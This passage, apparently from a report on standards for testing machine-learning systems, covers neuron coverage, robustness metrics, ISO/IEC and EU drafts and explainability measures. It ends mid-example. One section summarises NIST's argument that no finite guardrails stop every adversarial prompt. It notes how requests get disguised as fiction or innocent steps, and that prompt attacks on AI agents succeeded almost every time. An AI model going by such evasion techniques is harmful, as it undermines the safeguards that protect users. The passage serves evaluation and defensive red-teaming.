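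Pei and colleagues introduced the measure in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes the measure as a counterpart of statement coverage and reviews several finer versions, such as one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. The measure is attractive because nobody has to list the conditions of use or label anything.

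Researchers soon questioned the value of coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that tests guided by coverage had found faults mainly because the test generators were searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that increasing coverage did not help improve robustness.

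The largest early challenge came from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020). One difficulty it shows is that coverage depends on the chosen threshold. In its example network of six neurons, the same input gives a coverage of 4/6 (67%) at a threshold of 0 and 1/6 (17%) at a threshold of 0.75. The main study used eight networks that read handwritten digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles. The researchers altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack methods, adding a term that favoured activating more neurons. Varying the settings produced 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images in total.

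They then asked whether suites with higher coverage were better. With eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they had 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. Tests with higher coverage also tended to look less natural. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, one was strongly positive and 44 were negative. Three of 64 were strongly positive between coverage and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. An experiment with digits showed why raising coverage can make the answers less even. Images of an 8 tended to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make every image look like an 8. Afterwards 45% of the network's answers were "8", although each digit had started with a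 tenth of the images.

These results are strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about using coverage to judge a set of ordinary photographs. Every defect in the study came from an attack, and an attack that also has to raise coverage will probably be worse at causing errors. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the greatest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues wrote that they were not calling the measure useless.

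In 2023 Yuan and colleagues tried to repair neuron coverage with a version called NLC, which has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, objected that NLC lacks properties any coverage measure needs. Adding a test should never reduce coverage, but it can reduce NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests, and in the critics' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

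The newest evidence concerns language models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested a range of these coverage measures on five models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The measures tracked how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly the inputs covered the categories in 30 of 33. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, and using coverage to guide test generation raised the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%.

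A tester might reasonably use neuron coverage to notice that a test set lacks variety, if calculating it takes little enough compute. A standard should not accept high coverage as evidence that testing was sufficient, and on present evidence it should not set a minimum either.

### Separate parts and feasible costs

Although testers cannot take a single large network apart, designers can divide the work among several models that pass each other results people can understand. The scale might have one model that finds the fruit in the picture and cuts it out, and another that names it. Testers could then check each model separately, testing the second on perfect cut-outs made by hand.

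Good parts can still make a poor whole. If the first model succeeds on 98% of pictures and the second names 97% of perfect cut-outs correctly, the pair should be right about 95% of the time:

0.98 × 0.97 = 0.951

But real cut-outs are a little ragged. If they reduce the second model's accuracy to 94%, the pair is right only 92% of the time and fails the requirement. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend testing each module alone and then in longer and longer chains, working from both ends of the system. They also accept that dividing a system up may reduce its performance, so a buyer may have to choose between a system that performs slightly better and one that is easier to check.

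Time and money limit how much can be tested. If photographing and labelling an item takes 30 seconds, 20 photographs for each of the 15,625 combinations would take about 2,600 hours, and 20 for each of the 25 pairwise tests would take about four hours. A single live test of a missile or an aircraft may cost more than the supermarket's entire test programme. Seif and colleagues note that shortages of time and money lead to small samples and hurried evaluations. Designers can make testing faster and less expensive by making a system easy to reset, run automatically and test in pieces, which is another reason to think about testing before the design is fixed.

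### What testers need from the vendor

A vendor may be able to meet every condition so far while an outside tester can meet almost none, because the tester has only the finished product, not the model and data behind it. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States point out that many design decisions are hard to work out from the deployed system alone. They want assessors to inspect the training and evaluation data, compare them with data from where the system is used, review the source code and retrain the model independently.

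Access to the training data can change a verdict. Suppose the supplier had tested the scale on 2,000 photographs and reported that it got 1,930 right, or 96.5%. An assessor finds that 1,000 of those photographs were also in the training data, which nobody could have discovered by examining the scale. The model got all 1,000 of these right, but only 930 of the 1,000 new ones, or 93%, so the scale fails.

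Testers also benefit from the model's internal scores, its logs and an account of how it reaches decisions. Porter and colleagues asked for contractual rights to the decision-making and learning processes of military systems, and to the data those systems generate. To protect their algorithms, some programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how a system made decisions or let them attach instruments, so testers could not examine the workings of a system that its developer understood well. They argued that without a model of how a system decides, testers can only test exhaustively, which is impossible, or accept an unknown risk.

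That argument is too strong for the supermarket. Testing the scale on a random sample of items from the shop gives a sound estimate of its error rate there, without anyone looking inside it. But the estimate holds only for that shop and others like it. The argument is much more convincing for armed forces, which need to predict how a system will behave in places where they have never tried it.

The Pentagon has since adopted much of it. Under the DoD manual, which took effect in December 2024, test organisations work with the programme manager to write access into contracts, including access to the developer's computing environment, the training and validation data, the models with their trained parameters, and the training methods. The developer has no access to the independent test dataset, which shares no examples with the developer's data. The manual does not apply to generative AI or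 to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the department considers its test procedures for them immature.

Vendors object mainly that their algorithms are proprietary. The objection has some force, since a buyer with full rights could give a firm's work to a cheaper rival at the next contract. Porter and colleagues conceded that granting such rights is against developers' interests and that the department had historically failed to obtain them. The data may also contain other people's private information. Seif and colleagues observe that the government, too, may hold sensitive mission data that would improve a model but that it cannot give to the developer.

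Testers can avoid some of this conflict by examining data and models on the vendor's computers without taking copies, and by agreeing to limits on what they publish. Smith and colleagues suggest running a copy of the system in a software container, an isolated environment in which assessors can modify the code without damaging the working product. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, still predicts that the Defense Department will push for greater intellectual-property rights and require more data from contractors. A buyer without the Pentagon's bargaining power would do well to agree on access before signing, because the vendor has little reason to grant it afterwards.

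## How can a standard measure robustness?

A requirement that a system be "robust" cannot be tested until someone states what has to stay the same and what may change. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the EU's AI Act, calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and argues that both depend on the system and its surroundings. The supermarket, for example, wants its scale to stay accurate under several kinds of change. A customer may disguise saffron with a strip of brown paper, which is deliberate manipulation. Condensation may form on the camera, which is natural corruption. The chain may install the scale in a shop where most people bag their fruit, which is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Each kind of change needs its own metric.

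### Three metrics

For deliberate manipulation, the usual metric is accuracy under the worst change within a stated size. A photograph counts as a success only if no permitted change makes the model wrong:

robust accuracy = photographs the model gets right under every change of size ε or less ÷ all photographs

The size ε (epsilon) depends on how testers measure distance. A colour photograph of 100 × 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) in 255 steps. One common measure is the largest change to any single number. Another is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every number changes by 0.03, the largest change is 0.03, but the Euclidean distance is:

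√(30,000 × 0.03²) ≈ 5.2

A test report that gives ε without naming the measure is therefore impossible to interpret.

For natural corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed the mean corruption error in 2019. Testers damage the photographs in several ways, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, they add up the model's five error rates and divide by the total for a reference model on the same pictures. The mean of these ratios is the final score, and lower is better. With invented figures for the scale:

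| Corruption | Scale's error rates, mild to severe | Scale's total | Reference total | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 4%, 6%, 10%, 16%, 24% | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Camera noise | 5%, 9%, 14%, 22%, 30% | 80 | 100 | 80% |

The mean corruption error is 70%. This score is useful for ranking models but less useful for choosing one to buy. It gives both kinds of damage equal weight, even if the shop has condensation every cold morning and rarely has a noisy camera. It also depends on the reference model, so a supplier can improve the score by choosing a bad reference model. A standard should also require the separate error rates.

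For distribution shift, testers measure the drop in accuracy on new sites or periods:

drop = accuracy on familiar data − accuracy on new data

For the scale, the drop is 96.5% − 80% = 16.5 percentage points. The supplier could have found much of it before the sale by keeping whole shops, or whole months, out of the training data and testing on those. Splitting all the photographs at random would not have worked, because photographs from the same shop would have ended up in both the training and test sets.

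Accuracy can shift even if the model handles every single condition as well as before. In the first shop, the scale gets 96.5% of the 300 unbagged items right each day, but only about 73% of the 700 bagged ones. In a second shop, with 700 unbagged items and 300 bagged ones, the same scale would reach:

0.7 × 96.5% + 0.3 × 73% ≈ 89%

A buyer needs the accuracy for each condition, not just the drop, to do this sum for any shop. The drop can also make a bad model look good. A rival scale that is 70% accurate in the laboratory and 68% accurate in the shop has a drop of only two points, but it is too inaccurate to be worth buying. Any standard that limits the drop therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy.

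### Attacks and proofs

Testers can measure the drop and the corruption error directly, but not robust accuracy, because no one can try every permitted change to a photograph. Instead, they have to find upper and lower bounds for it.

An attack is a program that searches for a change that makes the model wrong. It generally works out which small adjustments would most increase the model's error, makes them, and repeats. If it succeeds, the photograph is definitely not safe. A failed attack doesn't show that the photograph is safe, because a better search might have succeeded. A verifier tries to prove mathematically that no permitted change alters the answer. If it finds a proof, the photograph is definitely safe, but the photograph may also be safe when the verifier fails to find one.

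Suppose testers run the attack and the verifier on the same 1,000 photographs, with the same ε and the same version of the model. The model still classifies 600 correctly under attack, and the verifier certifies 420. The worst-case accuracy on these photographs is therefore between 42% and 60%, with 180 photographs undecided because they survived the attack but were not certified. The model passes if the contract requires 40% and fails if it requires 65%. If the contract requires 50%, these results don't settle whether the model passes, and the testers need a stronger attack or a better verifier.

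Suppliers have an incentive to report only the attack result, because it is the higher figure, and to use a weak attack, which raises it further. A standard should therefore require suppliers to report both figures, describe the attack and state how long it ran.

The gap exists largely because verifiers have to simplify. For example, a toy model might have one input, the brightness x, ranging from 0.4 to 0.6. It computes a = 3x and b = 2x, and outputs "pear" whenever a − b − 0.1 is above zero. That expression equals x − 0.1, which is at least 0.3, so the output is always "pear".

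A simple verifier tracks the range of each quantity separately. It finds that a lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and b between 0.8 and 1.2, and then combines the lowest a with the highest b:

1.2 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.1

The result is below zero, so the verifier cannot rule out a different answer, although a and b can never take those two values at the same time. Splitting the brightness range in half solves the problem:

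For x from 0.4 to 0.5: 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.1

For x from 0.5 to 0.6: 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.2

Both results are above zero, which completes the proof.

Here, one split produced two cases. Splitting the range of each of 100 inputs in two produces 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, and the photograph has 30,000 inputs. Practical verifiers use far more efficient splits, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network. This helps explain why NIST's 2025 outline described formal verification as out of reach for most large models. Requiring it is more realistic for a small network that reads a handful of sensors than for one that processes images from the scale's camera.

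### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, so it can handle much larger ones. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer wins the vote clearly, a small change to the photograph cannot overturn it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the answer is safe within this Euclidean distance, called the certified radius:

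R = (σ/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

In the formula:

- R is the certified radius.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, or roughly how strong it is.
- pA is the probability that the model gives its most common answer on a noisy copy.
- pB is the same probability for the runner-up.
- z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into the point on the bell curve that has that much of the area to its left, so z(0.5) = 0.

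Suppose σ = 0.5 and the model answers "pear" on 90% of noisy copies and "apple" on the other 10%. Since z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28:

R = (0.5/2)(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

No change with a Euclidean distance below 0.64 can stop the vote from coming out as "pear".

More noise does not always give a larger radius, because it also makes the fruit harder to recognise. If doubling σ to 1.0 reduces the vote to 70% against 30%, the radius falls to 0.5 × (0.52 + 0.52) = 0.52. A test report should also state two conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee applies to the system that votes and not to the original network, so the shop's scale would have to run the vote for every pear. Testers can only estimate pA and pB from a limited number of copies, so they should use cautious estimates and state how confident they are in the result.

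### Pixels and real hazards

What does a radius of 0.64 protect the scale from? If the change is spread evenly over all 30,000 numbers, each can change by only:

0.64 ÷ √30,000 ≈ 0.0037

One step of brightness is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Darkening the whole picture by one step falls outside the guarantee, although no customer would notice the change. A thin plastic bag that lightens the picture by raising every number by 0.1 produces a distance of about 17, or 27 times the radius, yet any cashier would still see a pear. The guarantee does cover changing one number by more than half its range, but that hardly ever happens in a shop.

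A small change to an input can also change the correct answer. Altering a few pixels can turn a 3 on a label into an 8, and a model that still outputs 3 is then wrong.

Pixel distances make most sense when an attacker can edit the digital image. For other hazards, a standard should describe the permitted change in physical terms, such as a range of brightness, an angle of rotation or an amount of condensation. Physical descriptions can also make proofs easier. If only the overall brightness varies, the verifier has a single number to split, as in the toy model, although it still has to follow the effects through the whole network.

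There is little evidence that a supplier can run one of these tests and infer the results of the rest. Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions in 2020, and found that robustness to artificial changes, including noise and attacks, often barely carried over to natural shifts in the data. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, but still left a considerable gap. The models were all trained for one image-recognition task, so the relationship may be different elsewhere. Even so, a standard should require separate evidence for each kind of robustness unless a supplier can show a link for its product.

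### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The main international standards on the robustness of neural networks are the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), outlines three families of methods. Statistical methods compute a measure from many test inputs, and formal methods use mathematical proof. Empirical methods include field trials, benchmarking and "a posteriori testing", in which the assessment comes after the system has produced its output. Running the supermarket's system in a real shop on a Saturday would be a field trial.

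Part 2 (ISO, 2023) describes how to choose and apply formal methods, and notes that the result may be a proof, a counterexample or neither. An acceptance criterion based on formal methods therefore has to specify how to count inconclusive cases, like the 180 photographs above. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists voting as due to end on 27 April 2026, and ISO has since listed the vote as closed and the document as under development. The draft text (ISO, 2025) is the most detailed of the three parts on how to decide whether a system is robust.

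The draft distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise is an in-domain problem and Austrian German is an out-of-domain one. A change in the mix of speakers, from half men and half women to 80% men, also counts as out-of-domain. This division does not correspond to the three kinds of robustness. The draft treats deliberate manipulation as in-domain. It also discusses distribution shift under the in-domain heading, although its definition of out-of-domain robustness covers data that are "distributed differently". The committee should resolve this inconsistency before publication, since the choice of group affects which tests an organisation picks.

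Organisations also have to decide what counts as good behaviour. Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes. It does not cover whether an AI agent repeats its own behaviour on an unchanged task. Sensitivity allows the output to change within limits. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influenced the output, and ISO concedes that a person has to judge this subjectively. Reachability concerns whether a system that acts in a sequence of steps can end up in a particular set of states, for example whether a robot can end up in a stairwell.

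The draft then offers several ways to measure the result. The simplest is the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions. Another is the failure rate on a targeted test, which suits in-domain hazards that testers understand well enough to model. In one of the draft's examples, testers swap neighbouring characters in a text to imitate typing errors and check whether the output changes. The test with darkened photographs works the same way. The scale failed on 6% of those pairs, so it would not pass if the supermarket had set a limit of 5%.

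For rare failures, the draft borrows from reliability engineering. Suppose the scale may fail on no more than one condensation pattern in a million. Simple random sampling would need several million patterns to check this. A technique called multilevel splitting first finds the patterns that bring the model closer to a mistake, then samples near those to find patterns that bring it closer still. If one pattern in ten gets through each of six stages, the estimated failure rate is:

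0.1⁶ = 0.000001, or one in a million

With 1,000 patterns per stage, that takes about 6,000 trials. But the result is an estimate, not a proof, and it can be badly wrong if some failures lie in a region that the early stages discarded.

Two of the draft's other measures can be used to compare models but not to set a pass mark, because ISO advises against using either as an absolute assessment. One is based on how easily small changes move an input across a decision boundary, and the other on the geometric curvature of the outputs. The draft also suggests that low entropy, meaning that a model puts nearly all its confidence in one answer, indicates robustness. That is a doubtful test, because attacks often make a model confidently wrong.

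Testers must set a threshold before the assessment for each measure that can produce a verdict, and must justify it. The draft gives no threshold values, and an organisation that sets no threshold at the start may choose one during development, after looking at the model's baseline performance. That makes it tempting to choose a threshold the model will meet.

Testers must examine each kind of disturbance separately where they can, and also in meaningful combinations. For the scale, this would mean testing condensation, dim light, and condensation in dim light. After release, the organisation must regularly collect data that represent actual use and test against the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher. If a model keeps learning in service, its owner has to test it on both the old data and the new, in case it learns the new apples but forgets the old ones. ISO also recommends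 a check when engineers move a network to different hardware, because the new hardware may round numbers differently, which can affect the network's robustness.

The section on deliberate manipulation is the weakest. Its two sentences recommend measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum disturbance and name some methods of attack. They don't require testers to use a strong attack or more than one attack. Two laboratories could follow the draft and get results of 60% and 85% for the same model because one attacked it harder. Formal methods could supply the missing lower limit on robustness. The draft describes attacks and formal methods as complementary, but it doesn't call for reporting their results together.

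### The European draft

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a European standard is supposed to turn this requirement into technical specifications. Companies may have trouble finding that standard by its number. In February 2026, robustness was still covered by prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", which ETUC described as about to go to the European Commission, ahead of a public enquiry. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, listed 18229-2 as a standard on transparency, with logging and human oversight as parts 1 and 3. The list did not include accuracy or robustness.

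Accuracy and robustness reappeared on 4 August 2026 as two new projects. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of the German standards institute DIN, has accuracy as part 4 and robustness as part 5 (planned number DIN EN 18229-5). The European Commission's request had already listed the two separately. An older, non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers readers to prEN 18229-2, now the number for transparency.

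DIN's entry for part 5 gives no date for a public enquiry, and part 5 may differ from the combined draft. That draft was meant to provide "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications, according to its scope as reproduced in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) by ISS, the Serbian standards institute. Part 4 has kept this general approach and is not specific to any sector, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 5 will probably be similar.

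*Lost in Vagueness* criticises this approach. The Commission recognised in its request that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from according to a system's purpose, but the planned standards did not offer that much detail when the paper appeared in November 2025. The paper proposes several layers of standards that incorporate context. There is a good case for layers, because a general European standard cannot set a limit on condensation for a shop scale. It could, however, require the supplier to name the disturbances, choose a metric for each and fix the thresholds in advance, much as ISO's draft does. Without at least that requirement, a supplier could claim to meet the standard after testing its system only on some photographs with a little added noise.

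### NIST's proof

Most of these methods test a fixed system against a fixed list of disturbances. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from carrying out forbidden requests, and an adversarial prompt is a request worded to get past them. The proof concerns deliberate manipulation of systems that people instruct in words, so it does not directly apply to fog or new shops.

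In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

1. Assume that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt makes a longer one.
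2. Choose a large number n, and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt x: "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits." Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose that a checker, meaning any program that verifies proofs, could confirm the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
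4. That program is short. If its fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, it needs only about 20 more bits to store n. So a program of 10,020 bits outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output.

This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

The argument establishes that for every checker, there are true statements it cannot confirm. Vassilev concludes from this in one sentence that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that step needs more support. The statements the checker cannot confirm are about the length of the programs that output a prompt, which a filter doesn't need to know to block the prompt. A filter that refuses everything is a finite rule that stops every attack, though it also makes the chatbot useless. An impossibility theorem about guardrails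 would have to assume that the system still answers legitimate requests, and this proof does not.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter. The list would be too long for anyone to compile, but that is a practical obstacle, not a logical one. Even prompts of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and the space, number 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³.

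There are better reasons than the extension of Gödel's theorem to doubt that a chatbot which passed a security test in January is still secure in June. Human language offers endless ways to disguise a request, for example as fiction, as a professional question or as a series of innocent-looking steps. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

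NIST uses the proof to argue against "one and done" security. If every fixed set of guardrails has a gap, an organisation has to keep looking for gaps and closing them. NIST recommends constant red-teaming to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. This is compatible with the proof, which doesn't give attackers a method for finding the prompts that work.

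Given that aim, a standard could have testers record how much work it takes to break the system, rather than whether anyone can. If skilled red teams needed a median of 5 hours to get past the guardrails in January and 60 hours in June, the defences have improved, though they are still not perfect. The figure depends on the red team's skill, and a new kind of attack could cut it to an hour overnight, so testers should always report it with a date.

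## How can a standard test whether a model is interpretable?

Robustness tests count failures, and fewer is better. Explanations are harder to score because people want them for different reasons. Suppose the supermarket lets its scale flag customers who may have entered the wrong product, and one Saturday a guard stops 40 flagged customers at the exit. The supplier's developer wants to find the fault and needs to know which parts of each picture led to the flag. The cashier has two seconds to decide whether to believe the next flag. An investigator asks why it happened that Saturday and not a week earlier, and the answer depends on stored records as much as on any explanation. A customer wants to know what he supposedly did wrong and how to dispute it.

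No single metric can serve all four. A map showing the influence of each of the picture's 30,000 numbers may suit the developer but be useless to the cashier. The message "this looks like an avocado, but you entered onions" helps the cashier and the customer but gives the developer almost no information. The map would score higher than the message on a test of how closely an explanation follows the model's calculations, but lower on a test of how quickly people understand it. A standard therefore has to require the supplier to name the audience and the purpose before anyone chooses a metric.

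### NIST's four principles

The NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties for systems that are meant to be explainable, but sets no pass marks. The last column of the table adds an example of a failure for the scale.

| Principle | What it asks for | A result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evidence or reasons for outputs or processes | The scale flags a customer and gives no reason |
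| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation | Most cashiers cannot tell from the message what to check |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output | The message blames the colour, but changing the colour never changes the flag |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | The scale names a fruit when someone puts a shoe on it |

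The first principle is the easiest to test and the least useful alone, because it sets no standard for the quality of the reasons. A scale that always displays "matched on colour and shape" would satisfy it.

Testers can fail a system on the second principle only after someone has specified the audience. Phillips and colleagues use the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as an example. It doesn't explain why forecasters expect a tornado, which is appropriate for people who need to reach a cellar. An engineer debugging the alert system would need far more information. Added detail can make an explanation harder to understand, so the same explanation may do well on the third principle and badly on the second.

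The third principle is the hardest to turn into a test. In 2021, NIST wrote that metrics for explanation accuracy were still being developed, whereas measures of whether a decision is correct were already established.

Knowledge limits look much easier to test. NIST's example is a bird classifier that, given a picture of an apple, should answer that it found no bird. The supermarket could put 200 shoes, sponges and toys on the scale and count how often it names a fruit, then count how often it rejects real fruit. However, the NIST report found little work on evaluating this principle and gave no methods for it. Testing the requirement for sufficient confidence also involves checking separately whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

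### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. SC 42 prepared this technical specification, which came out in September 2025. INCITS has adopted the text unchanged in the United States. The specification uses "explainability" as an umbrella term that includes interpretability.

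The specification rightly starts from purposes, with separate headings for the objectives of users, developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects" (the people a decision affects). About 25 of its pages describe methods of producing explanations, and about two cover evaluating them. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply, so a product can hardly fail it as a whole. A buyer who wants a pass-or-fail test has to build one from the specification's concepts.

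Some of those concepts are useful for a test. A draft from March 2025 distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which would be enough to reach the decision whether or not the model used it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. "Your income is too low" may be an adequate justification, since a bank could refuse on that ground alone, but the rationale is the postcode. In the draft, an explanation can express either one, so a contract that only requires "an explanation" would let the bank give a reason that had no part in the decision, and the contract should require the rationale instead.

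The draft also defines behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's real decisions. Suppose the bank explains its model with the rule "refuse if repayments exceed 35% of income". Testers apply the rule to 1,000 applications and get the model's answer on 940 of them:

940 ÷ 1,000 = 94%

The bank would fail if the contract required 95%. But a high figure is not enough to show that the model uses the rule. If applicants with high repayments mostly live in the same few postcodes, the rule could match the predictions of a model that uses only postcodes. Phillips and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani that makes the same point: an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead people about the model.

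### Removing what the explanation names

Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it reflects what really drove the output. The most common test is to remove the features it names and see whether the output changes:

drop = score with everything visible − score with the named features hidden

Suppose the scale gives a picture of a mango a score of 0.90 for "mango", and the explanation highlights three of the picture's 20 regions. Testers paint those three grey, and the score falls to 0.20. They then paint three randomly chosen regions instead, repeat this many times, and get an average score of 0.80. The drop is 0.70 for the highlighted regions and 0.10 for random ones, so the highlighted regions do seem to matter to the score.

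The result can mislead because no mango in the shop has grey squares on it, so the model may be reacting to a strange picture rather than to the missing information. Comparing with randomly placed squares helps only partly, since many of them will land on the empty plate. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by removing the important pixels, retraining the model on the altered pictures and measuring its accuracy. The retrained model has been trained on pictures with grey squares, but it is a different model from the one in the shop.

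Another problem arises when a model has two ways of reaching the same answer. Suppose it recognises a banana from either its sticker or its curve:

| What the model can see | Score for "banana" |
|---|---|
| Sticker and curve | 0.9 |
| Sticker only | 0.9 |
| Curve only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

An explanation that names the sticker gets a drop of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so the sticker appears irrelevant. But a customer who moves the sticker to a melon will get the melon at the price of bananas. Retraining without stickers would not reveal this either, because the new model would learn the curve instead. Testers should therefore remove features in combination as well as one at a time, and add them where they don't belong.

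### Stability and agreement

The same example shows why two sound methods can give different results. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The sticker raises the score by 0.8 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.4, and so is the curve's. Removing one feature at a time gives both of them zero, since the remaining feature still raises the score by 0.8. Both results are correct because the two methods measure different things.

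Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, turned such differences into metrics. The simplest is feature agreement:

feature agreement = features in both top-k lists ÷ k

Here k is the number of top features that people look at. Suppose two methods explain the same refused loan:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debts (against) | Debts (against) |
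| 2 | Income (against) | Years in job (against) |
| 3 | Years in job (in favour) | Postcode (against) |

Debts and years in job appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement also requires the same position, and only debts meets that condition, so it is 1/3. Sign agreement requires the same direction of effect and is also 1/3, because years in job counts for the applicant on one list and against her on the other. Which of these explanations she received would depend on the software the bank had installed.

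Testers can use the same formula to measure stability, by comparing one method's lists before and after a tiny change to the input. If adding €10 to the applicant's income replaces one of the three features, stability is 2/3. A method that gives every applicant the same list would score 100%, so stability means little without a test of faithfulness. If the tiny change alters the model's reasoning, as it may in a brittle model, the explanation should change too.

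Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about how often explanation methods disagree. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, SHAP and LIME agreed well when the features were whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For two other methods that score single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. In a follow-up study of about 25 practitioners, 86% of responses came from people who either chose between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite, or did not know how to choose.

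*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem: Explanation Consensus as a Training Objective* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can adjust while they train a model. Once a supplier can train for agreement, a high score is weaker evidence that the explanations are true, so requiring a minimum level of agreement may not be a good test. Low agreement is still a useful warning, and a standard could require suppliers to report it and say which method they rely on and why.

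### Do people decide better?

Forward simulation, unlike these measures, involves people, who see an input and predict what the model will do. If cashiers predict the scale's output correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 75% with them, they have learned something about the scale from the explanations. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a refused applicant needs. In this test, people see an input and the model's output, and predict how the output would change if the input changed in a particular way.

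More detail about how a model works doesn't always help people. In a study of house prices that NIST describes, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of this detail, perhaps because more of it overloaded them. According to Krishna and colleagues, the same research found that a supposedly interpretable model can make people worse at spotting and correcting its mistakes.

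For operators, a test should measure decisions. Suppose the scale is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, cashiers accept 90% of its correct answers and catch 60% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% and catch only 40%, because a wrong answer that comes with a reason is more convincing. Their share of good decisions is:

Without explanations: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

With explanations: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%

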